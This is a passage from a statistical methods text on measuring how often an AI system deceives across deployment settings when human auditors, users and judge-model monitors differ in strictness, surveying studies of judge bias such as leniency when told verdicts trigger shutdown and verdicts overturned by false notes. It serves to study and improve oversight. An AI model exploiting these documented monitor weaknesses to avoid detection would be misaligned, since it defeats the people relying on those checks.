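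This is the earlier model for text summaries, except that severity has the opposite sign. θ is now how deceptive transcript *t* is, γ is the severity of observer *o*, and δ and τ are again the difficulty of rubric item *i* and of the step up to score *k*. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* compares the model to a logistic regression with an indicator for every person and item. The model uses only the scores that observers gave, so the analyst doesn't have to fill in missing ones.

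The sign of γ needs care. Most Rasch programs subtract severity because a strict examiner gives low marks, but a strict auditor gives high deception scores. Sachdeva keeps the usual sign in the hate speech study, so a rater with high "severity" labels *fewer* comments as hateful.

The setting effect is the difference between the average θ in the two settings. Each transcript belongs to only one setting, just as each original observer saw only one, so the analyst can't estimate θ freely for every transcript and also include a separate effect for each setting.

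Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) may have run into this problem in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. They reanalysed OpenAI data in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. When the researchers added the source to the Rasch model, they could not estimate its effect "due to identification issues", probably because each summary had only one source.

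A related problem arises when observers score different transcripts from the same setting. If users score one random sample of public-chat transcripts and auditors score another, the grid of observers and settings is connected, but no transcript links the two groups. A program that estimates each θ as a free parameter will treat the two groups as disconnected. The analyst should instead treat the transcripts as random draws around their setting's average, which is reasonable if the organiser sampled them at random.

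The Rasch model suits ordered ratings on several rubric items, especially when many observers overlap irregularly. Its standard form assumes that each observer's severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) instead lets severity depend on the quality of the previous case. A rater might mark an average essay down after reading an excellent one, and an auditor might let a mild evasion pass after reading a blatant lie. Scoring transcripts in random order stops such effects from favouring one setting.

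### What programs do with disconnected data

All three methods need connected data, but most programs will produce an answer without it. With only the three nested reports, a regression's result can depend on the order of the columns. R's standard regression function, lm, keeps the first of two identical columns and prints "NA" for the second, so it assigns all 8 points to the sandbox or the auditors, whichever the analyst lists first. The Python package statsmodels normally picks the solution with the smallest coefficients, which splits the 8 points equally between the two, as a ridge penalty does.

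Mixed models are more dangerous because their output can look normal. A model with fixed effects for settings and random effects for observers attributes all 8 points to the setting, because it assumes that observer severity averages zero in every setting. The uncertainty it reports depends on *t*, which the data can't determine with one observer per setting. Some Rasch programs instead treat all the transcripts as random draws from one population and give each observer a fixed severity, so they attribute the whole gap to the observers. In both cases, the split depends on the model's assumptions, as it depends on the priors in a Bayesian analysis.

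The Rasch program Facets checks for disconnected subsets and reports which observers and transcripts belong to each, but it still prints all the estimates on what looks like a single scale. Someone who reads only the final table could therefore compare estimates from different subsets.

### Whose scale, and for which rubric item

The estimates don't depend on which observer serves as the baseline, but the levels do:

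| Scale | Public chat | Internal tools | Audit sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Monitor's | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Auditors' | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The differences between settings are the same in every row. None of the rows gives the true rate of deception, so a report should give the figure as "12% on the auditors' scale", not just "12%". The best baseline is usually an observer who has covered every setting and uses a standard that readers understand. This is often a human panel, even when judge models do most of the scoring.

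Sachdeva shows how to put judge models on a human scale. Human ratings of 50,070 social media comments were used to estimate each comment's hatefulness and each rubric item's difficulty. Nine language models then rated 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. The analysis kept the estimates from the human ratings fixed and estimated only the models' severities and the steps between scores. All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human did.

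A single severity for each model was too simple. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and rubric item that Sachdeva tested, the model's severity on that item differed significantly from its overall severity. Chance would produce about nine such results at the loosest threshold used, so most of the differences are probably real. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they generally rated comments less readily as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

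Sachdeva also reversed the order of the questions, which made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose a more hateful rating, lowering the odds by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A judge model therefore needs a new severity estimate when its prompt changes.

Differences between rubric items can even reverse which judge is stricter. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared how often three judge models flagged failures in the same chatbot conversations about mental health:

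| Judge model | Failures to keep appropriate boundaries | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemini | 5.4% | 1.5% |

GPT-5 flagged more boundary failures than Claude, but Claude flagged nearly four times as much unsafe advice. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models scored 2,904 records of coding agents' work, with inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Some models consistently scored more harshly than others.

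The analyst can let severity vary by item, as Sachdeva did, or fit a separate model for each item. Either approach needs enough overlap on every item. If auditors and users have both scored public-chat transcripts for deception but only the auditors have scored them for unsafe advice, the analyst can't estimate how strict users are about unsafe advice. Zhang and Esposito, whose reviewers also differed by item, point out that if one correction is used for every item, a firm that repairs whatever scores worst may repair the wrong thing.

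### Carrying the uncertainty in severity into the setting effect

Analysts often estimate the observers' severity, correct the scores, and then wrongly treat the correction as exact. Suppose users have scored 1,000 public-chat transcripts, and auditors have scored 1,000 sandbox transcripts but only 100 from the public chat. The analyst adds 5 points to the users' 4% and compares the result with the auditors' 12%. Treating the 5 points as exact gives a setting effect of 3 points with a standard error of 1.2. The 95% interval is then about 0.6 to 5.4, so the effect looks real.

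But the 5 points came from the auditors' 100 public-chat transcripts. Allowing for that raises the standard error to 3.0 and widens the interval to about −3 to 9.

Fitting settings and observers in a single model gives the right standard error for each setting compared with the baseline. To compare two other settings, the analyst also needs the covariance between their estimates:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) = \text{Var}(\hat\beta_1) + \text{Var}(\hat\beta_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\beta_1, \hat\beta_2)$$

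With 1,000 transcripts in each cell of the five-cell grid, the estimates for the sandbox and the internal tools differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Both estimates share the error in the auditors' public-chat figure, so leaving out their covariance would overstate the standard error as 1.9.

A bootstrap is a more general solution. The analyst draws transcripts at random with replacement, keeps all the scores for each one together, refits the whole model and records the setting effect. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Sunkavalli used this method with student essays and found that the 219-point spread in severity between judge models had an interval of only 212 to 226. That interval reflects only the choice of essays, so an analyst who wants conclusions about auditors in general also has to allow for having sampled only a few of them.

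When a judge model has scored every transcript and humans have scored only some, the analyst can correct the judge's average directly:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on all transcripts} + \text{average of (human − judge) on the shared ones}$$

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) builds prediction-powered inference into standard hypothesis tests so that they account for the error in the correction. If the analyst applies the correction separately in each setting, the judge's bias can differ between settings without affecting the comparison, but the human panel still has to be equally strict in every setting.

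The humans must score a random sample from each setting. If they score only the transcripts that look suspicious, they will measure the judge's bias only on those transcripts. The same guide advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with the human scores is below 0.2. At 0.2, even an unlimited number of judge scores adds at most as much information as collecting 25% more human scores, whereas at 0.5 it can add as much as doubling the number of human scores.

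### How much the corrections change

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that adjusting for the raters changed which systems ranked highest. T5's summaries had the highest raw average of any model's, but after the Rasch adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the human-written summaries. They conclude that the raw averages had favoured some systems because lenient raters had scored them.

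That explanation may not be enough, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. Each system should therefore have had a similar mix of strict and lenient raters, and their severities should mostly have cancelled out. The change could also come from the analysis, which fitted a separate model for each system. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing the results assumes that something, such as the raters' average severity, was the same in all of them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept.

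Fitting a separate model to each group of observers is safer when the analyst only wants correlations, because correlations don't depend on where each scale's zero is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one Rasch model to eight human raters and another to 17 judge models, all scoring the same 1,600 summaries. After adjusting for severity, the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 with only the three expert raters and the seven largest judge models. Humans and judge models therefore disagreed about which summaries were good as well as how strictly to score them, and correcting for severity can't remove the disagreement about which were good.

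In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) combined Rasch-style scores with a model of pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They applied the combined model to GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, and estimated that GPT-4 favoured longer answers and answers from its own developer's models. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about 10% of chatbot pairs differently.

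The evidence for some of these biases is weak. Katoch and colleagues include a term for judge severity in their model but report no estimate of it. They describe a bias towards the second answer as confirmed, but its interval, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero. They give no interval for the estimated preference for models from the same developer. If GPT-4 was the only judge, the data also can't separate such a preference from those models being better. In simulations with 30 models, the corrected method usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons, but this shows only that it works when the biases take the form they assumed.

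Sunkavalli's study is easier to interpret because all 12 judge models scored all 977 Portuguese essays three times. With no missing scores, simple averages and two Rasch programs ranked the judges in the same order of severity. Differences among the essays and their prompts accounted for 60% of the variation in scores, and judge severity for 17%. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which an additive model treats as noise.

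Sunkavalli also tested how well a severity correction works on new essays. Without one, the judges' typical error against the human scores was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting each judge's average bias, estimated from ten human-scored essays, reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only slightly further, to 160. Most of the error remained, but this matters less when comparing settings than when grading students, because random disagreements about individual transcripts average out over a large sample.

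### A new version of a judge is a new observer

Judge models also change when their developers update them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that the same answers can get different scores simply because a different model is scoring them. An analyst who gives the old and new versions the same indicator assumes they are equally severe.

In the five-cell example, suppose the monitor's developer updates it after it has scored the internal tools, and the new version flags 6% of sandbox transcripts. If both versions are treated as one observer, the sandbox rate appears 1 point lower than the internal rate in the monitor's scores but 2 points higher in the auditors' scores. With equal numbers of transcripts, the regression averages the two differences and estimates that the sandbox rate is 0.5 points higher. With a separate indicator for each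 version, the estimate stays at 2 points, because neither version has scored both settings and so neither provides evidence about the difference between them.

An update can therefore break a link the design depends on. The company can restore the link by running the new version on the stored internal transcripts, or prevent the break by keeping the old version available until the study ends.

It is hard to predict whether a newer judge will be more lenient or stricter than the older one. In Sunkavalli's five pairs of older and newer judges, two of the newer ones were more lenient and three were stricter. The Claude Sonnet models became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points stricter with the next. Without a correction, that second update would make a class of students suddenly appear to get much worse. Scoring 100 anchor essays with both versions removed this false decline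 on average, leaving an error of about 13 points either way.

Updating a judge model can change more than its severity. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three openly available judge models on 348 machine-learning research proposals. On a pool of ordinary proposals, the new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which a severity correction can mostly handle. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, but its scores no longer distinguished good proposals from bad ones, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

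Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 judge calls on anchor items before a new version of the judge scores anything important. If nearly all the scores fall on one value, the new version should not be used. If its ranking of the items differs from the old version's by more than the old version's rankings vary between runs, old material has to be scored again. A severity correction is enough only if the average alone has changed. The anchors should resemble ordinary cases, because the new version of Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchor set but only 0.11 stricter on the pool, where the difference could have been chance.

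A smaller check can detect a change in severity between versions. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. An organiser should base the number of anchors on the smallest change that would affect the conclusion. In the five-cell example, the setting effects are 1 to 3 points, so even a small change in the monitor's severity would affect the conclusion.

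## When an observer's bias changes with the setting

The estimates so far assume additivity, meaning that an observer has the same bias in every setting. On that assumption, the five-cell grid of users, auditors and monitor implied that users would flag 7% of sandbox transcripts. Suppose they score a random sample and flag 11%:

| Observer | Public chat | Audit sandbox | Sandbox minus public chat |
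|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4% | 11% | 7 |
| Auditors | 9% | 12% | 3 |
| Auditors minus users | 5 | 1 | |

The setting effect is now 3 points on the auditors' scale and 7 on the users'. Statisticians call this an interaction and add a term for it:

$$y_{os} = \mu + \beta_s + \gamma_o + \kappa_{os} + \varepsilon_{os}$$

Here γ is the observer's usual bias, and κ is how far the observer's bias in a particular setting departs from it.

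With 1,000 transcripts in each cell, the 4-point disagreement has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.03). The disagreement remains when measured in odds rather than percentage points. The auditors' odds of flagging a transcript are 38% higher in the sandbox than on the public chat, while the users' odds are nearly three times as high.

A regression without κ would give a setting effect of 5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 6.8. That interval excludes both the auditors' figure of 3 and the users' figure of 7. Adding κ shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. With a κ for every cell, the model fits any grid perfectly, and the overall setting effect depends on how the analyst chooses to average over observers. Someone who wants to predict user complaints should use 7 points, while a regulator that has adopted the auditors' standard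 should use 3.

The new cell also weakens the estimate that the internal tools are 1 point worse than the public chat, even though that estimate doesn't use the new cell. The estimate comes from the auditors alone, and they disagree with the only other group that scored two settings.

### A bias that every observer shares

An interaction is at least visible when enough cells are filled. A bias that affects all observers equally in one setting is not. Suppose that all three observers score all three settings, and the results match the additive model exactly:

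| Observer | Public chat | Audit sandbox | Internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Auditors | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Monitor | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Nine figures and five unknowns leave four checks on additivity, and this grid passes them all. Those checks can't show why the figures are 3 points higher in the sandbox than on the public chat. The system may deceive more often in the sandbox. Or it may behave the same way in both settings, while the sandbox's invented names and half-finished files make innocent behaviour look suspicious, so that every observer flags 3 points too many there.

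If all observers share a bias in the sandbox, its column in the design matrix is identical to the column for the sandbox, so the two effects can't be estimated separately. The nested design has the same problem with the auditors' bias. Full crossing removes the biases that differ between observers, but it counts the shared bias as part of the AI system's behaviour.

### How constant error rates produce a changing bias

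An observer's bias can change between settings even if the observer's habits don't. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, everywhere. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and θ the true rate of deception, the auditor's flag rate is

$$p = h\theta + f(1 - \theta) = f + (h - f)\theta$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the classical relationship for misclassified data. The auditor's reports then depend on how much deception there is to find:

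| True rate | Reported rate | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | +4.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 |

When the true rate of deception is below 20%, false alarms outnumber missed cases and the auditor reports too high a rate. The two errors cancel at 20%, and above that the reported rate is too low. Between settings with true rates of 2% and 20%, the auditor reports a gap of 13.5 percentage points instead of 18, because the formula multiplies every true difference by *h* − *f*, which is 0.75 here. If every observer had these error rates, their reports would agree perfectly but understate the setting effect by a quarter.

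When observers have different error rates, their bias will seem to interact with the setting. A second observer who catches 50% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would report deception in 2.0% and 10.8% of transcripts in the same two settings. The difference between the auditor's reported rate and this observer's grows from 4.5 points to 9.2, though neither has changed their standards.

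This gives one way to read the 11% cell. If users and auditors each have constant error rates and do better than chance, both groups understate the true setting effect, so it must be at least 7 points. The auditors' *h* − *f* would then be only three sevenths of the users', so the professional auditors would be much worse than the users at telling deceptive transcripts from honest ones. If that seems implausible, at least one group's error rates probably changed between settings.

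Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates these two sources of error for a judge model that compares two versions of an AI agent. With settings in place of versions, the equation is

$$\text{reported gap} = (h_1 - f_1)(\theta_2 - \theta_1) + (h_2 - h_1)\,\theta_2 + (f_2 - f_1)(1 - \theta_2)$$

The first term shrinks the true gap but keeps its sign. The other two are nonzero only if the observer's error rates change between settings, and they can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one. When deception is rare, changes in the false-alarm rate cause most of this distortion. If 5% of transcripts in the second setting are deceptive, a false-alarm rate 3 percentage points higher there adds 2.85 points to the reported gap, while a hit rate 10 points higher adds only 0.5 points.

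### Judge models and the information around a transcript

Such changes occur in judge models. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Each model judged the responses once with a neutral instruction and once with each of three added statements: that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, that low scores would lead to it being permanently shut down, and that high scores would lead to it being released to millions of users. Since the responses never changed, any shift in the verdicts came from the statement or from chance.

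On two sets of safety tests, all three statements made the judges more lenient, by 2.2 to 3.5 points on average. The largest single shift on these tests was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on 150 borderline harmful responses. The share it labelled unsafe fell by 9.8 points, from 33.1% with the neutral instruction to 23.3% when it was told about the release. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a reader would probably not have noticed the effect.

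The pattern is less uniform than the averages suggest. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but they include comparisons in which nothing changed. In their full results for the safety tests, about 46 comparisons moved towards leniency, 10 stayed the same and 16 moved towards strictness. On a third set of general questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled borderline answers unsafe up to 12.5 points less often but labelled refusals unsafe up to 11.3 points more often. Gupta and colleagues didn't test any of the leading proprietary models.

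Even a 3-point shift would matter in the running example, where the setting effects are 1 to 3 points. A company might tell its monitor that a flag will halt a deployment, while the judge in a sandbox has no such information. Because the three judges' averages moved in the same direction by similar amounts, adding more judges like them would not have exposed the shift. In a crossed design, most of the shift would have appeared as better behaviour.

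Other information makes judges diverge. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied AI agents that answered questions after reading other people's supposed answers. Six judge models rated the agents' final answers twice, once without seeing those other answers and once with them. The analysis gives each judge a severity, β, and a separate response to context, γ:

$$\text{rating tendency} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

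θ is the quality of answer *i*, and α is how well judge *j* distinguishes good answers from bad. The last term applies only when the judge sees the other answers, with *d* equal to 1 if they were all correct, −1 if they were all wrong and 0 if they were mixed. On questions about common misconceptions, γ was 0.64 for Mistral, close to zero for Qwen and negative for the other four. Showing the same material to all six therefore raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. An average over the panel would hide much of this, but a crossed design could detect it.

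A judge can be misled even when it has access to evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), the judges could run code and query databases to check an agent's work. A single false note, such as a claim that a domain expert had found the work incomplete, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had previously got right. When two Claude models changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, they had usually investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

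That 40% comes from notes that were always wrong. Real notes are often right, so they should affect a flag rate less. But they may be more common in some settings than in others. Internal logs might come with a label from a first screening, while sandbox transcripts have none. Brown and colleagues also found that, on four of five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure misled judges more than notes claiming success did, so mistaken labels of both kinds wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

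A judge can also go wrong by ignoring information it needs. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judge models altered safety policies. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They did much better when the same categories were labelled "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", which suggests that they could interpret the policies but defaulted to what they had learned about safety in training.

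Explanations helped the judges with slang and events too recent for their training, but did not consistently help with regional terms, most of which the judges probably already knew.

This rigidity produces a setting-dependent bias when the rules differ between settings. Suppose 5% of transcripts from the internal tools break a rule that applies only there, and the judges ignore that rule. They will all understate misconduct in that setting by 5 percentage points while appearing perfectly consistent.

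### Ten languages and one common judge

A large test by government AI institutes shows how hard it is to tell whose standards have shifted. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Canada and Kenya tested two language models in ten languages. A single judge model scored the responses in every language. Human annotators scored them too, but each institute covered only one to three languages.

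The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 5% or less in four of the languages. If languages are settings, the common judge connects the whole grid, but additivity can't be tested where an institute covered only one language. The data fit equally well whether the Japanese annotators were unusual or the judge struggled with Japanese. An analyst would reach the first conclusion by assuming that the judge was equally strict in every language, and the second by assuming that all annotators were equally strict.

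Japan's annotators also worked differently. For part of the test they used their own three-level scheme, and they could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each response. Seeing the verdicts may have pulled their labels towards the judge's. If so, independent annotators would have disagreed with the judge even more.

The 18.9% is not simply a measure of strictness either. Among the 800 Japanese responses for which the report gives a full breakdown, the judge missed 159 that the annotators regarded as refusals and accepted another 59 that they considered unacceptable. It never rejected a response that they accepted.

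The same breakdown illustrates how a fixed habit can produce different gaps:

| Model tested | Annotators rejected | Judge rejected | Gap, in points | Share of annotators' rejections the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.3% | 10.3% | 10.0 | 51% |
| Second | 7.5% | 2.8% | 4.8 | 37% |

The gap in points was twice as large for the first model, but the difference between the two shares in the last column could be due to chance. The judge may have missed a similar fraction of both models' bad responses.

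Vij and colleagues are fairly confident that differences between languages reflect behaviour. They attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English evaluations to real differences in content and the rest to the evaluators. Their finding covers only human evaluations, so it doesn't explain the disagreement with the judge in Japanese.

The claim is plausible, since models often answer differently in another language. The Korean results on attempts to override a model's instructions roughly support it, with 127 mismatches due to content and 19 due to evaluators. But mismatches in opposite directions cancel, so the evaluators' share of the mismatches can differ from their share of the setting effect. Of the 127 content mismatches, 98 were attacks that succeeded only in Korean and 29 were attacks that succeeded only in English, a net difference of 69. All 19 evaluator mismatches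 made Korean look worse, which raised the net difference to 88. Evaluators therefore accounted for 13% of the mismatches but 22% of the net difference. In an extreme case, with 80 content mismatches split evenly and 20 evaluator mismatches all in one direction, evaluators would account for the entire gap.

Deciding which mismatches were due to content also required judgement. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The French team describes similar English and French answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. The Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems had expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright violations no longer did so.

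In a follow-up test of AI agents, the institutes improved the design by using two judge models and keeping the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet from the annotations (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Depending on the language, disagreement with the annotators ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

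The two judge models may well share a weakness in Mandarin, as the three judges in the study of consequences shared a tendency towards leniency, so their shifting together does not establish that the Mandarin annotators were lenient. The English data could provide better evidence, because institutes from Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English labels. If they scored the material independently, the results would show how strict the four institutes are relative to each other in English. Using those figures for Japanese or Korean would still require the annotators to be as strict in that language as in English.

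### More cells and more observers

Filling more cells can reveal an interaction, but small ones are hard to detect. With 1,000 transcripts in each of the four cells at the start of this section, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it is about 5 points or larger. Detecting a 3-point interaction, which is as large as the auditors' whole setting effect, with the same probability would take about 2,800 transcripts per cell. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence for additivity. The interview study did detect a varying gap between two reviewers, who had nine batches in common.

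Adding observers helps in a different way. Suppose that each observer's bias in a setting departs from their usual bias by a random amount, with standard deviation *w*. If one observer links two settings, the setting effect includes two of these departures, with a total variance of 2*w*². Averaging over *O* linking observers reduces it to 2*w*²/*O*. With *n* transcripts per observer in each setting and a standard deviation of *s* for a single score, the full variance is

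$$\frac{2}{O}\left(w^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}\right)$$

If *w* is 2 points and about 10% of transcripts are flagged, the standard errors in points are as follows:

| Linking observers | 1,000 transcripts each per setting | Unlimited transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When an observer's bias changes with the setting, adding a second observer improves the estimate more than collecting unlimited transcripts from the first. This changes the ranking of designs. The hub design, in which one observer covers every setting, is very efficient if each observer's bias is the same in every setting (additivity), but any change in the hub observer's bias between settings enters the estimate in full.

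The analyst also needs at least two linking observers to estimate *w*, and two give only a rough estimate. In the example, users put the setting effect at 7 points and auditors put it at 3. The average is 5 points, but if we treat the two as a sample from a wider population of observers, its 95% interval runs from about −20 to 30.

Averaging removes only independent departures. If the departures of each pair of observers correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the observers are judge models with similar training, the standard error can't fall below 2 points however many observers there are. A panel that mixes auditors, users and models from different developers should do better than a larger panel of one kind, but any bias that all of them share will remain in full.

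### Cases with known answers

To detect a shared bias, the analyst needs a standard that doesn't depend on the observers' opinions. One option is to plant cases with known answers in each setting. Staff could have the system falsely claim to have run a test, and include equally awkward sessions in which the claim is true. The observers score these cases without knowing which they are, and the analyst calculates a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each setting.

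Suppose the auditors catch 80% of the planted deceptions in both settings, but wrongly flag 5% of the honest cases on the public chat and 8% in the sandbox. The correction for known error rates, (*p* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*), then gives

$$\text{public chat: } \frac{9 - 5}{80 - 5} = 5.3\%, \qquad \text{sandbox: } \frac{12 - 8}{80 - 8} = 5.6\%$$

The setting effect falls from 3 points to 0.2, so nearly all of it was false alarms.

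Each setting needs its own known cases, because a common set of anchor transcripts can show whether observers differ in severity but not how a setting's own material affects them. Li makes this point about companies that keep rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs. Even if the rescoring shows that a judge hasn't changed, the judge may be inaccurate on new outputs.

It is also unsafe to measure error rates in one setting and apply them in another. In the example above, using the public-chat rates for both settings would give an estimate of (12 − 5)/75 = 9.3% for the sandbox and a setting effect of 4 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 3. The correction divides any change in the error rates by *h* − *f*, so the mistake is largest when the observer is least accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates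 for all the systems being compared can give the estimated difference between them the wrong sign.

Unlabelled data from the new setting can't guarantee that an observer's bias is corrected. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for judges that report a probability that an answer is correct. Two settings can differ only in the true answers, and any method that lacks those answers must then be badly wrong in at least one of the settings. In their experiments, adjusting the probabilities with labels from another subject did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler adjustment with 16 labels from the new subject did harm in 9%.

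Sixteen labels, however, are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. In the example, uncertainty about the two false-alarm rates alone would give the corrected setting effect a standard error of 3.2 points with 200 honest cases per setting, or 1.4 points with 1,000. Because deception is rare, the organiser should plant many more honest cases than deceptive ones. With 200 deceptive cases per setting, uncertainty about the hit rates alone would give a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

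Corrections based on too few labelled items can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected for a judge's error rates separately in each catalogue of products. For one catalogue of films, one of the judge's two error rates depended on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

If the question is only whether misconduct exceeds some limit, the analyst can adjust the limit for the judge's errors instead of adjusting the results. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit α into the flag rate expected at that limit from a judge with known error rates, *f* + (*h* − *f*)α. A limit of 5% deception becomes a flag rate of 8.75% on the public chat and 11.6% in the sandbox. The auditors reported 9% and 12%, slightly above these rates, which suggests the same mild problem in each setting.

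The true answers must also be known, because labels from a human panel show only how often an observer agrees with the panel. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), an analyst can correct for the panel's mistakes if its error rates are known and the panel and the judge err independently. If both miss the same clever lies, the judge will look more accurate than it is. Agreement among judges can't replace labels either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that measuring how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects requires trusted labels, regardless of the reliability statistics.

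Testing a rating scale on answers known to be right or wrong can reveal weaknesses that statistical checks miss. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate such answers. Without access to the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. When they could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The statistical model had passed its usual technical checks, which test the calculation and can't show whether the ratings measure quality.

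Planted cases, like anchors, work only if observers treat them as they would ordinary cases. It also helps to present them with everything that normally accompanies a transcript in that setting, including screening notes and statements about consequences. The organiser can then remove those extras, or attach them to transcripts from another setting, to see how much they influence the verdicts. Because the transcript stays the same, the organiser doesn't need to know the correct verdict, but this comparison will miss any bias that comes from the transcripts themselves.

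### Outcomes that don't depend on an observer

Some of a system's claims can be checked directly. A server log can show whether it sent an email, and a test can show whether it repaired a program. Support tickets served as a similar check in the interview study, though they came from users with biases of their own.

Li used such outcomes to check judge models on a large scale, with 35 AI coding agents and 250 real software problems. Software tests had already shown whether each agent's repair worked. Three judge models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, assessed the repairs without seeing the test results. Each judge's verdicts gave 20 comparisons between an older and a newer version of an agent. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, a change in the judge's accuracy caused a detectable error. In eight cases, a judge's verdicts implied a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm.

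The judges tended to accept more failed repairs from more capable agents, presumably because those repairs looked more convincing. The same pattern appeared with eight configurations of a different coding agent. If all the judges make this mistake more often with more capable systems, they will agree that the newest version is better but overstate the improvement. Correcting the newer version's scores with error rates from the older version raised the typical error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase probably came from sampling error, which the correction magnifies.

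An outcome measure can miss behaviour that matters. In Li's second set of tasks, two customer-service agents differed by 9 points in how often they left a company's database in the correct state. One judge ranked them in the opposite order because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check ignored. If the company cares about procedure, the judge may have caught something that the check missed. The measure also has to be equally accurate in every setting. A server log that records everything in the sandbox but only some events on the public chat would again confound the observer's bias with the setting.

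### The Hui-Walter method

Epidemiologists often have to assess two diagnostic tests without knowing which patients are ill. The Hui-Walter method does this by applying both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of illness. For an AI system, two observers correspond to the tests and two settings correspond to the populations.

Take the two observers from the error-rate example, with true rates of 2% on the public chat and 20% in the sandbox. If they score the same transcripts and make their mistakes independently, their verdicts will combine like this:

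| Verdicts | Public chat | Audit sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Only the first flags | 5.7% | 12.0% |
| Only the second flags | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither flags | 92.4% | 77.2% |

Each column has three independent figures, because the four must add up to 100%. The two columns therefore give six figures for six unknowns, which are the two true rates and each observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The equations have one sensible solution, which recovers the true rates of 2% and 20% without any known answers.

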